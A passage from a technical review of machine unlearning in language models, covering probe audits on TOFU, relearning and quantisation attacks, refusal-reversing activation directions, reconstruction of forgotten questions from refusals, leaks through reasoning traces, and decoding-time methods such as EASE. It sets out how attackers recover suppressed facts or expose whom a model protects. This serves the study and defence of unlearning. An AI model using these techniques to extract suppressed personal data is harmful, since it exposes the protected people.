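H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and the error is a cross-entropy in bits. A better classifier might find more information, so the estimate is meant as a lower bound.

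For a TOFU question about the writing style of the author Xin Lee Williams, the probes estimated a 0.92 probability of forget-set membership before unlearning and 0.85 afterwards, so the trace had survived. For another TOFU question, about a popular book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.17.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Gradient Difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss added.

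| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retain-only | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

Every method passes the forget-quality test but leaves more residual knowledge than the retain-only model has. The ranking by residual knowledge was the same in Gemma and Qwen, but the individual values look imprecise. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y; B), which depends on the original model and not on the unlearning method, but in the table the sum ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

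A bigger problem is that the probe detects whether a question belongs to the forget set, not whether the model still holds the answer, such as Basil's birthplace. A model trained to refuse questions about Basil has to distinguish them from questions about other authors, so it could score badly on this audit even if it no longer held the city. Goel and colleagues didn't test DPO with a refusal target, and they leave probing for specific attributes to future work.

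The membership signal seems somewhat related to recoverable facts. Across the three model families, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that fine-tune the unlearned model. A standard test for membership in the training data correlated at only 0.39 to 0.51.

### Whether a detectable fact is a usable one

A probe is a separate program with its own weights, so it could pick up a pattern that the model never uses, or learn part of the answer from its own training examples. It might then decode a fact from the activations even if that fact cannot affect the model's output.

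Models can hold facts that they fail to use. Before any unlearning, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* trained Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU in English and then asked it the questions in German. The model's answers about the forget set scored 11 out of 100. Telling it to reply in English raised scores for German questions by 61 points. This small change to the prompt made the facts usable, which is a reason not to dismiss such facts as harmless, but it doesn't show that every fact a probe finds can be made usable.

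To answer the objection, the model itself must produce the fact after an intervention that contains no information about it, and the same intervention must fail to recover the fact from a retain-only model. If both conditions hold, the fact was in the weights and the model could use it. A probe trained to read Basil's birthplace would also need to be tested on a retain-only model, because his surname reveals the city.

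Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still holds. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, even though jailbreaks have extracted the supposedly lost knowledge from such models. A probe uses only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and the weights may hold more information. RMU's low score of 0.08 bits is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

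### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The obvious way to restore a fact is to train the model on the forget set again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with Llama 2 on TOFU, and models that had gone through gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly regained their old answers. But the retraining data contained those answers, so even a retain-only model would eventually learn them. Only the speed of relearning is evidence that a model still held the facts, and Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable standard for how fast it must be to show this. Some defences also slow down fine-tuning without removing any facts.

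They avoid the problem by never showing the model the facts they test. The procedure is:

1. Choose a set of facts that are independent of one another, and split it at random into T and V.
2. Unlearn both T and V.
3. Retrain the model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Suppose the facts are the randomly generated birth years of invented people, so knowing one person's birth year doesn't help predict another's. If retraining the model on some of these birth years (T) raises its accuracy on others (V), the additional correct answers must already have been in the weights. Retraining only undid whatever stopped the model from giving them.

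Behind this is a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had removed the answer, nobody could predict from the resulting weights which year was correct. In symbols, with Y as the answer, θ as the original weights and U(θ) as the weights after unlearning,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

High accuracy on V shows that this condition fails. Low accuracy doesn't prove that it holds, because a different attack might do better.

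Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three methods: Gradient Difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. Some of the facts came from the model's original training, including the years of twentieth-century events, questions from academic exams and a set of hazardous knowledge. Each experiment retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

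For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had not done much damage to other knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the event dates.

The ratio slightly overstates recovery, because the questions were multiple choice with four options and a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 70.4 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the original model's advantage over the guessing level of 25 per cent. The models also only had to recognise the right answer, and Proud and Fram's experiments with film directors suggest that recognising a fact can be much easier than producing it.

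The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35 per cent after Gradient Difference and training on incorrect answers. As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its accuracy peaked at 31.2 per cent, which would be a recovery rate of about a third if the original model knew almost all the birthdays. So these two methods may have removed most of this information, or hidden it where retraining couldn't reach it.

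This matters for TOFU because its model also learned Basil's biography through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late additions are superficial and easier to reverse. Success on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method would work on a person who appears in a model's original training data. RMU left the least residual knowledge in the probe audit but was the least resistant to retraining here. The two studies used different facts, but a method that scrambles activations could plausibly defeat a probe while leaving the information in the weights.

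The researchers also tested whether their method would detect knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning in the upper half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while the model kept most of the others. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy back to 83 per cent. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, however, recovering the facts in T might not recover those in V, and the test would miss them.

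Roger's post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes current techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". One reader replied that the test might be too harsh, because removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap that only the missing facts would fit, and a little training on related text might then restore them. Roger doubted that such a gap would be safe, since an attacker could exploit it too. The reader's objection seems reasonable for a novel, whose characters and events are connected. It seems much weaker for random birthdays, because a gap that determined the missing year would itself contain the information.

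None of the three methods was refusal training or preference optimisation, so the 88 per cent figure does not cover DPO. The same experimental design would work just as well for DPO.

### Other authors' names and an unlearning direction

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* studies a case closer to refusal. After Llama 2 had unlearned ten TOFU authors, the researchers tried to restore the authors' full names by training it on one of two small datasets. One contained other questions about the same people, such as where Basil was born. The other contained questions in the same form as the forgotten ones, but about the full names of authors in the retain set.

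The second set worked better with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on Basil's other facts recovered nothing, even though his name appears throughout those questions and answers. A few updates on other people's names brought the missing names back. Those updates couldn't have taught the model "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", and only an exact full name counted as a success. The likely explanation, based on the token scores, is that unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock wording, so training on that wording let the model produce the names again.

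The paper reports that safety training such as DPO, which trains a model to give refusals in place of answers, was far more vulnerable to this than the unlearning methods were. The reason may be that DPO acts mostly on the opening words of a response, which are the words the new training examples reward. As a remedy, the researchers reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. With gradient ascent, 50 steps on the varied questions were enough to stop the names from returning. A developer who builds preference pairs could vary the questions in the same way, but the result for gradient ascent doesn't guarantee that this would work for DPO.

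*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* tested refusal-target DPO and reversed much of its effect without retraining the model. Training on "I don't know" answers for two authors lowered Qwen's score on English questions about them from 93 to about 3. The researchers then trained a second copy of the original model to refuse questions about different authors from the retain set. They averaged the difference between this copy's activations and the original's on the same questions, which gave them a direction for each layer that represented the general effect of refusal training.

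They subtracted this direction from the first model's activations in three neighbouring layers while it answered questions about the forgotten authors. Qwen regained about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge and Gemma-2-9B about 90 per cent. Random directions of the same size had much weaker effects. A direction calculated from English questions also restored some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO showed the same pattern, so the direction is probably not just the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models.

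This is the best evidence here that a refusal trained with DPO can leave a fact both present and usable. The direction came from other authors, so it could not contain Basil's birthplace, and the model stated the answers itself. However, the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget set, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. Their comparison with random directions also doesn't show how often a retain-only model would guess correctly under the same treatment. With only two authors in each forget set, a few lucky guesses could affect the result.

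### How rounding the weights can undo unlearning

A forgotten fact can also return without an attacker. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind NPO, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can reverse unlearning. Models trained with a safeguard for other knowledge kept an average of 21 per cent of the information they were supposed to forget before quantisation, and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation.

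The cause is rounding. For a block of weights stored with N bits, the step between neighbouring permitted values is

Δ = largest absolute weight / 2^(N − 1)

and every weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.230 to 0.235. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both the old and the new value become 0.2 and the change vanishes. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625. The old value becomes 0.23125 and the new one 0.2375, so the change survives.

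A small change to a weight can still matter at 4 bits if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. For a change of 0.005 and a step of 0.1, that would happen to about one weight in 20. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the quantised models are nearly identical when most weights fall into the same interval before and after unlearning. Unlearning methods usually keep changes small to protect the model's other knowledge.

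One experiment used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and scored how closely the model's continuations of passages matched the novels' text, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retain-only | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is a control that many recovery experiments lack. Rounding adds no information about the novels, and it hardly changed the retain-only model's score, so the unlearned model's rise from 12.4 to 70.9 must come from information still in its weights. Rounding also raised the unlearned model's score on related material it was meant to keep, from 35.1 to 50.4, which fits the idea that rounding undid the unlearning as a whole. Gradient ascent without any safeguard stayed at zero, but only because it had ruined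 the model.

The effect persists with newer methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation raised one measure of memorised Harry Potter text from 0 to 71 for SimNPO, but lowered it slightly, to about 8, for RMU. These studies don't include DPO with a refusal target. Lee and colleagues found that DPO against toxicity left every parameter almost parallel to its original, which suggests that refusals might be vulnerable too. However, the effect of quantisation depends on how many individual weights cross a rounding boundary, which can't be determined from direction alone.

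Unlearning survives quantisation better when it changes the weights more. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. In the Harry Potter experiment, the NPO model then scored 17.6 at full precision and 16.1 at 4 bits, but its score on the retain set fell from 49.4 to 34.9 with quantisation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trained a small set of added matrices instead of all the weights. Its NPO model's score barely changed, going from 16.76 to 17.03, with no loss on the retain set. Neither result shows that the novels are gone from the weights, because a strongly trained refusal could survive rounding just as well.

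## How refusals and reasoning traces can identify the person concerned

Even if a model keeps refusing when a question is reworded or asks for a rounded answer, its refusal can reveal something about the person it protects. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant trained not to disclose a patient's link to HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests the link.

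### What a refusal can reveal

Standard tests of unlearning mostly check whether a model reveals the most obvious secret, the withheld answer, for instance that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait City. A model may withhold this but still visibly refuse when it sees Basil's name, so an outsider can infer that somebody wanted him forgotten. If it discusses his books but refuses questions about his health, the refusals reveal what kind of secret there is. And a model that refuses whenever it sees his name may still respond to a description, such as "the florist's son who won the Prix Goncourt", by naming him or adding details.

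Refusals can also spread to questions near a forgotten topic. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" about some historical subjects, then asked 400 questions about neighbouring subjects in ten wordings each. Refusals and broken replies made up 4.2 per cent of the output. The rate was 0.5 per cent for space missions but 9 per cent for questions near the Cod Wars, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Someone who asked about many subjects might notice the difference, although 88 per cent of the questions drew no refusal in any wording.

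### How much one refusal tells an outsider

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2 per cent of ordinary questions about people and 95 per cent of questions about a person its developer has suppressed. An outsider knows that the developer has suppressed one of 200 people, but not which one. They pick a name at random, ask a question and get a refusal. By Bayes' rule,

P(suppressed | refusal) = (0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.19

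One refusal raises the probability that the person is the suppressed one from 0.5 to 19 per cent. It is still more likely to be an ordinary refusal, because there are 199 other people. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so a second refusal about the same person raises the probability to 92 per cent and a third to 99.8 per cent. If the suppressed person were one in a million, four refusals would raise it to 84 per cent.

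Making the model refuse more often in general does less to hide the person concerned than one might expect. With an ordinary refusal rate of 9 per cent, as on topics near the Cod Wars, three refusals about one of the 200 people still give an 86 per cent probability that this is the right person.

This calculation treats the refusals as independent, but in practice they often aren't. A chatbot with no information about someone may refuse every question about them, so the tenth refusal adds little to the first. If it refuses 95 per cent of questions about obscure people, a refusal about an obscure person is no evidence of suppression. A refusal is most informative when the model would normally be able to discuss the person. Wording that the model uses only for suppressed people would also be more informative than a plain "I don't know". Name filters in deployed chatbots can give outsiders the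 same kind of clue.

### Recovering the forgotten questions

In September 2026, Au and colleagues tested whether an outsider could discover what a model was supposed to forget. They applied three unlearning methods, DPO, NPO and LUNAR, to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, using the TOFU, DUSK and PISTOL datasets. LUNAR redirects the model's activations on forgotten questions toward those that go with "I don't know". PISTOL's questions are about relations between pairs of entities.

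The outsider in this test sees only the model's written replies and can ask between 500 and 5,000 questions, depending on the dataset. They have no access to the forget set, the original model, the weights or the token probabilities. They have questions from the retain set, which also mention the forgotten person because most people have public facts as well as private ones. The right name is therefore among the outsider's candidates from the start.

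The attack identified the forgotten person or pair in every combination of method, model and dataset. It also reconstructed 86 per cent of the forgotten questions on DUSK, 87 per cent on TOFU and 95 per cent on PISTOL. A reconstruction counted if a language model judged that it had the same topic as a forgotten question, even if the wording differed. Between 32 and 42 per cent of the questions the attack returned were not in the forget set.

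The attack reconstructed an average of 97 per cent of forgotten questions for DPO, 94 per cent for NPO and 78 per cent for LUNAR. NPO does not use refusals as its target, but its models' replies evidently looked enough like refusals to stand out. On PISTOL, NPO's replies had no measurable word overlap with the true answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96 per cent of the questions. A method that hides answers well may therefore still reveal that they were removed.

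The DPO result on TOFU is harder to interpret because the average overlap with the true answers was still 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.50 across models. At least one model probably kept giving many of the answers.

When models were made to forget two people at once, those two ranked highest on the candidate list in every run. But the outsider doesn't know how many people to look for, and the attack returned exactly two names in only 26 of 36 runs.

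These experiments are small and artificial. The largest had 223 candidate names, while a commercial chatbot can discuss far more people. The attack would also be much harder if the forgotten person were missing from the retained questions. Still, an employer or journalist who already suspects one person doesn't need to search a list of names.

### Asking without the name

A refusal that depends on a name may fail when the question leaves the name out. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tested this on well-known people with a method called ERUF, which finds a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes one person from others and weakens that direction. ERUF then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the resulting behaviour. Part of that training is DPO, which uses the weakened model's reply as the preferred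 answer and the original factual reply as the rejected one. Other parts penalise the facts and the tokens of the person's name.

The table shows how often questions to Llama-3.1-8B recovered information about the person.

| What the question contains | Before unlearning | SimNPO | LUNAR | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 12.9% |
| Only an alias | 88.9% | 87.9% | 69.7% | 22.5% |
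| Only a description | 69.7% | 85.9% | 71.2% | 21.3% |
| A clue about a relationship | 79.0% | 90.9% | 68.7% | 15.5% |
| A masked name | 40.0% | 38.2% | 49.1% | 21.7% |

SimNPO and LUNAR did badly even on direct requests because they had hardly unlearned anything, so their results don't show that leaving out the name made them fail. ERUF's figures are more useful because it lowered recovery on every kind of question. Even so, an alias still worked considerably better than a direct request, and questions in other languages recovered information 33 per cent of the time.

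A model may also stop writing a person's name but still associate other words with that person. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, ERUF removed the person's name from every reply, but words associated with the person became about three times as probable early in the reply as before unlearning. In the larger Llama, the same measure fell to about 7 per cent of its original level in one full run, but rose to 128 per cent when the researchers left out the penalty on name tokens. DPO therefore accounts for little of ERUF's success. Mahmood and colleagues also report that ERUF can suppress other musicians the model was supposed to remember, and don't claim that it deletes the information completely.

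### Completing partial personal data

Someone who knows a person's first name or bank may try to get the rest of that person's details from a model. Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) built a test for this in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, using 225 invented people with details such as phone numbers, bank accounts and diseases. They trained models on these details, then used DPO to make the models forget some of the people, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. DPO alone made the models answer "I don't know" to everything, so the table shows a version with a KL penalty that protects other knowledge. Each figure is the share of questions that revealed the right person's data.

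| Kind of question | Retain-only, Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.5% | 25.0% | 60.8% |
| New wording | 0.3% | 75.5% | 60.8% |
| One detail used to ask for another | 1.9% | 60.4% | 11.3% |
| Reversed question | 1.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| First name only | 0.9% | 13.4% | 2.0% |

On Llama 3.1, DPO seemed moderately successful on the original questions, but rewording them tripled the leakage. Given only a first name, the model revealed data about people it should have forgotten exactly as often as data about people it should have remembered. On Llama 2, rewording made no difference, and the model given only a first name revealed no more than a retain-only model would. NPO with the same penalty did worse than DPO on the original questions, leaking 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 and 67 per cent on Llama 2. The published Llama 3.1 figures for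 DPO and NPO with another safeguard are identical on four kinds of question, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.

The retain-only model's small leaks came from details such as usernames, which a model can guess from a name. After the best unlearning method, which was neither DPO nor NPO, the models still revealed 9 per cent of occupations and 6.7 per cent of diseases, but none of the data in most other categories. Parii and colleagues suggest that occupations and diseases are harder to remove because they have more associations in the network. Guessing may also explain part of this result, since there are far fewer common diseases than possible phone numbers.

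### Masking everyone's names

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for DPO in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge reports, then used DPO to discourage the models from writing personal data, with masked passages as the preferred answers and the original passages as the rejected ones. To test for leaks, they gave a model the text leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue.

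Llama 3.1 8B completed 48 names correctly before DPO and 3 afterwards. With 32 random attempts per passage and no first letter, the count fell from 226 to 14. The model's score on its medical task dropped slightly, from 0.74 to 0.70. DPO had much less effect on the 1B model, which completed an average of 14 different names before and 13 afterwards across several training runs.

The original 8B model, which had not been fine-tuned on the hospital's private reports, completed 83 names correctly in the first of these tests. Many of the hits must be guesses based on the first letter and the surrounding text. DPO brought the count far below that baseline, so it probably taught the model to avoid writing names in general and didn't remove information about particular patients. That may be enough for the hospital. A rule that applies to every patient also avoids the problem in the Bayes example,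 because a masked name doesn't distinguish one patient from another.

The same success is unlikely with famous people. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) ran DPO on the RWKU benchmark with Phi-3-mini and found almost no effect. After unlearning, the model's recall score fell from 0.523 to 0.516 on direct questions and from 0.601 to 0.600 on adversarial ones.

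### When the reasoning states what the answer withholds

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. In the trace, the model might write that Basil comes from Kuwait City and discuss whether to say so, then answer "I don't know". Anyone who can read the trace learns both where Basil comes from and that the model withheld it.

For a question q, a trace c and a final answer a,

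p(c, a | q) = p(c | q) · p(a | q, c)

Training only the final answer directly changes p(a | q, c), the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning trace. The model learns to write "I don't know" after a trace that contains the fact, but the loss doesn't train it to change the trace.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning traces to TOFU. GPT-4o wrote the traces, imitating those that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had produced for similar questions about real authors. They then fine-tuned a smaller reasoning model on the expanded dataset and compared three ways to train the refusal. Answer IDK changes only the final answer. Direct IDK replaces both the trace and the answer with "I don't know". Reasoned IDK uses a new trace in which the model considers the question, becomes less certain and reaches no answer. The paper calls all three preference optimisation,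 but they have no rejected answer and use the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new replies and the retain set.

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, repeated the comparison because they found that *R-TOFU*'s released model had collapsed. It solved none of the problems on a school mathematics test, while the model it was built from solved 62 per cent. They trained a replacement that kept this ability. The table shows both sets of scores after each model had to forget 1 per cent of the dataset. Higher scores mean less of the original answer or trace remained.

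| Variant | *R-TOFU*: answer | *R-TOFU*: trace | *CiPO*: answer | *CiPO*: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Direct IDK | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

In both studies, Answer IDK hid the answer but left most of the trace, as expected from the formula. The results for Direct IDK contradict each other, which makes the claim in *R-TOFU* that reasoned refusals work better than direct ones much less certain. Direct IDK also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.72 to 0.21 in the second study. All three variants reduced the replacement model's mathematics score to zero. Neither study therefore shows how these refusals work in a model that can still reason well.

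In the *CiPO* experiments, Answer IDK lowered the share of correct final answers to questions about real public figures from 80 to 5 per cent. The leakage score for the reasoning traces fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. Accuracy on questions the model was supposed to keep answering dropped from 79 to 10 per cent. Because the model refused questions about almost everyone, its refusals were less informative about any one person, but its traces still contained the facts.

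Hiding the trace from users would not stop every leak, because the facts can also come out when the model writes no trace. Yoon and colleagues forced models to skip their reasoning and answer immediately. After four passes through the data, a model trained with Direct IDK seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but its answers without reasoning still overlapped heavily with the true ones. A test that uses only the normal mode can therefore miss leaks that appear when the model skips its reasoning.

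### Answering as if the person were a stranger

The main proposed solution to these problems is for a model to treat a forgotten person as it treats people it has never encountered. Au and colleagues call this behavioural indistinguishability, meaning that an outsider shouldn't be able to tell from the replies whether a question belongs to the forgotten set. In the Bayes example, a refusal would then be equally likely for a suppressed person and a comparable stranger, so it would not change the odds. They argue that varying the wording of refusals probably isn't enough, because an outsider can look at their meaning and combine many replies.

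To avoid singling someone out, a chatbot has to respond to questions about them as it does to questions about strangers, whether by refusing or by inventing a biography. A test therefore has to distinguish refusals from inventions. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, scores refusal and leakage separately because an answer that shares few words with the truth could be either a refusal or an invention.

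*CiPO* trains a model to invent answers instead of refusing, partly because consistent refusals can reveal what it has forgotten. Like AltPO, it uses plausible false answers, but it also has the model write false reasoning that leads to each one. Each round of training treats the invented answer as preferred and the current model's own reply as rejected. On the public-figure questions, accuracy on retained facts stayed at 81 per cent. The model still correctly answered 32 per cent of the questions it should have forgotten, and its reasoning traces had a leakage score of 0.44. This is a better balance than the refusal variants achieved, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that the method completely removes the knowledge.

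Invented answers can also cause harm. Parii and colleagues asked a retain-only model about the latest bank transaction of Eero Viljo Martikainen, a fictional person it had never encountered. It answered €1,843.67 in June 2017, while the dataset's answer was €864.31 in November 2021. Asked about another fictional person's social media, it made up a username. For a real person, the same behaviour could produce a false bank record or direct strangers to somebody else's account.

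Having a model respond to questions about a famous person as it would for a stranger also works poorly. If a chatbot can discuss every recent winner of a literary prize except one, "I've never heard of them" stands out, and an invented biography is easy to check. Even a retain-only model would have this gap. For bank details and medical records, a developer can avoid both the gap and the false statements by having the model decline such questions about everyone. This is much less attractive when the secret is one fact about a public figure, because a rule broad enough to conceal it would also block many ordinary questions about other people.

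## Blocking an answer while the model is generating it

A company that wants its chatbot to decline every question about people's bank details can put the rule in the prompt, or run software that checks each reply before the user sees it, instead of training the model to refuse. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call such methods inference-time unlearning because they adjust the model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. Another name is decoding-time control.

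### Instructions, examples and garbled names

The simplest control is a sentence that the operator places before the user's question, such as "Do not discuss Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The model then generates its answer a to the question q from p(a | q, x₀) instead of p(a | q), where x₀ is the added text. This requires no access to the weights, so it works even on a model that the operator rents from another company. The added text can also contain sample questions with the desired replies, as in ICUL, one of the methods in the earlier forget-quality comparison. A user who persuades the model to repeat its instructions will learn whom the operator wants to protect.

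A list of thousands of names would not fit comfortably in a prompt. Ren and colleagues describe a variant that stores the data to be forgotten in a separate database, retrieves the relevant entry when a question comes in, and builds a confidentiality instruction from it. A company using this method has to keep a searchable copy of data it was asked to delete.

Another option is to garble the question. Every token enters the model as a vector, called its embedding. The ECO method uses a classifier to spot questions about the forget set, then changes the embeddings so that the model never receives the name intact. The developer must be able to feed vectors into the model, which most rented models don't allow. If the classifier misses a question, perhaps because it describes Basil without naming him, the model answers as it did before.

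### Learned soft prompts

A soft prompt is a set of vectors that don't correspond to words. The developer places them before the question's embeddings and trains them so that the model gives the desired replies, while keeping the model's weights frozen. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors has about 82,000 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's seven billion weights. SPUL, from the same comparison as ICUL, uses a soft prompt.

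Training a soft prompt requires access to the weights, because the gradients have to pass through the whole network, but removing one takes no training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists soft prompts among the tools that attackers use to recover suppressed knowledge. Someone who has the weights can leave out the protective soft prompt and train a new one to make the model reveal the fact.

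A few methods act deeper in the network. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes ARIA, which steers the residual stream when it detects a sensitive concept. ARIA needs access to the model's activations during every reply.

### Subtracting a helper model's logits

A more precise control would work out how much the forget set has raised the logit of each possible next token, then subtract that amount. In its simplest form, with z(v) as the main model's logit for token v and h(v) as a helper model's,

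z_new(v) = z(v) − α · h(v)

α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the main model gives logits of 5, 2 and 2 to Kuwait City, Cairo and Doha, treating each city as one token. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 91 per cent for Kuwait City and 4.5 per cent for each of the others. If the helper's logits are 3, 0 and 0 and α is 1, subtracting them leaves 2, 2 and 2, so each city gets a third. If somebody switches the helper off, Kuwait City's probability returns to 91 per cent from the next token.

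Giving each answer a probability of one third may not be the right target. If a retain-only model would give Kuwait City a 40 per cent probability because of Basil's surname, the helper should subtract about 2.7 rather than 3. Logit subtraction can in principle hit this target, which a blanket refusal can't, but it is hard to find the right amount without a retain-only model for comparison.

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the change in a small helper model before and after training:

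z_new(v) = z(v) + α · [h_trained(v) − h_initial(v)]

The developer trains the helper until the combined logits make the unwanted answers unlikely. This doesn't require access to the main model's weights, but it does require its full logits, which some commercial providers have begun to restrict. Running the helpers also makes every reply slower.

ULD, the method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), does the opposite, training its helper to learn the forget set and give every token the same score on the retain set. The software then subtracts the helper's logits using the first formula. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the helper should have no effect on questions about other authors. According to the paper, offset unlearning still trains its helper with a conventional unlearning loss, so it doesn't avoid the gibberish and lost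 knowledge that such losses can cause.

*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two small models as stand-ins for the existing large model and the ideal retrained one. The difference between the small models' logits estimates how retraining would have changed the large model's logits. The paper reports near-perfect results on TOFU and suggests using distillation, which trains a model to imitate the corrected outputs, to transfer the effect into the weights.

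EASE, the 2026 method from Cong and colleagues, starts from the same idea. If p_D is the deployed model and p_R the retain-only model, the ideal correction for an answer a is

Δ(a, q) = log p_D(a|q) − log p_R(a|q)

Subtracting Δ from log p_D gives log p_R by definition. Since p_R is unknown, EASE estimates the correction with two helpers:

z_EASE(v) = z(v) − β⁻ · h⁻(v) + β⁺ · h⁺(v)

The deletion helper h⁻ learns the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it, while the compensation helper h⁺ learns only those similar retained examples. Training pushes both helpers toward equal scores on the rest of the retain set, and also pushes the compensation helper toward equal scores on the forget set.

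Suppose a retained author from Doha closely resembles Basil. When asked for this author's birthplace, the main model gives Doha a logit of 5 and the two other answers 2 each. The deletion helper wrongly subtracts 3 from Doha's logit, but the compensation helper adds it back, so Doha keeps its 91 per cent probability. On the question about Basil, the compensation helper gives every answer the same value, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

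Cong and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated correction have a limited effect on EASE's answer probabilities. If the estimate is off by at most ε for every answer, apart from a constant that cancels in softmax, EASE's probability for each answer stays within a factor of e^(2ε) of the retain-only model's. An error of 0.5 could therefore raise or lower an answer's probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. The proof doesn't establish how large ε is in practice, and measuring it would require the retain-only model.

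### EASE on TOFU and MUSE

Cong and colleagues ran both their own method and the competing ones themselves. The table shows each method's combined score for forgetting and usefulness on TOFU, where 1 is the maximum. DPO uses "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: 1% | 5% | 10% | Llama 3.1 8B: 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
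| EASE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| ULD | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

EASE had the best score of any unlearning method in five of the six settings. Its score of 0.67 is higher than the retain-only model's 0.64, which is no advantage if the aim is to match that model. Cong and colleagues' formula for DPO has no retain loss, so adding one might have prevented DPO's collapse on Llama 2. Offset unlearning scored 0.49, 0.00 and 0.06 on Llama 2, although its own paper reports results equal to or better than direct fine-tuning. One of the two teams may have found better settings for it.

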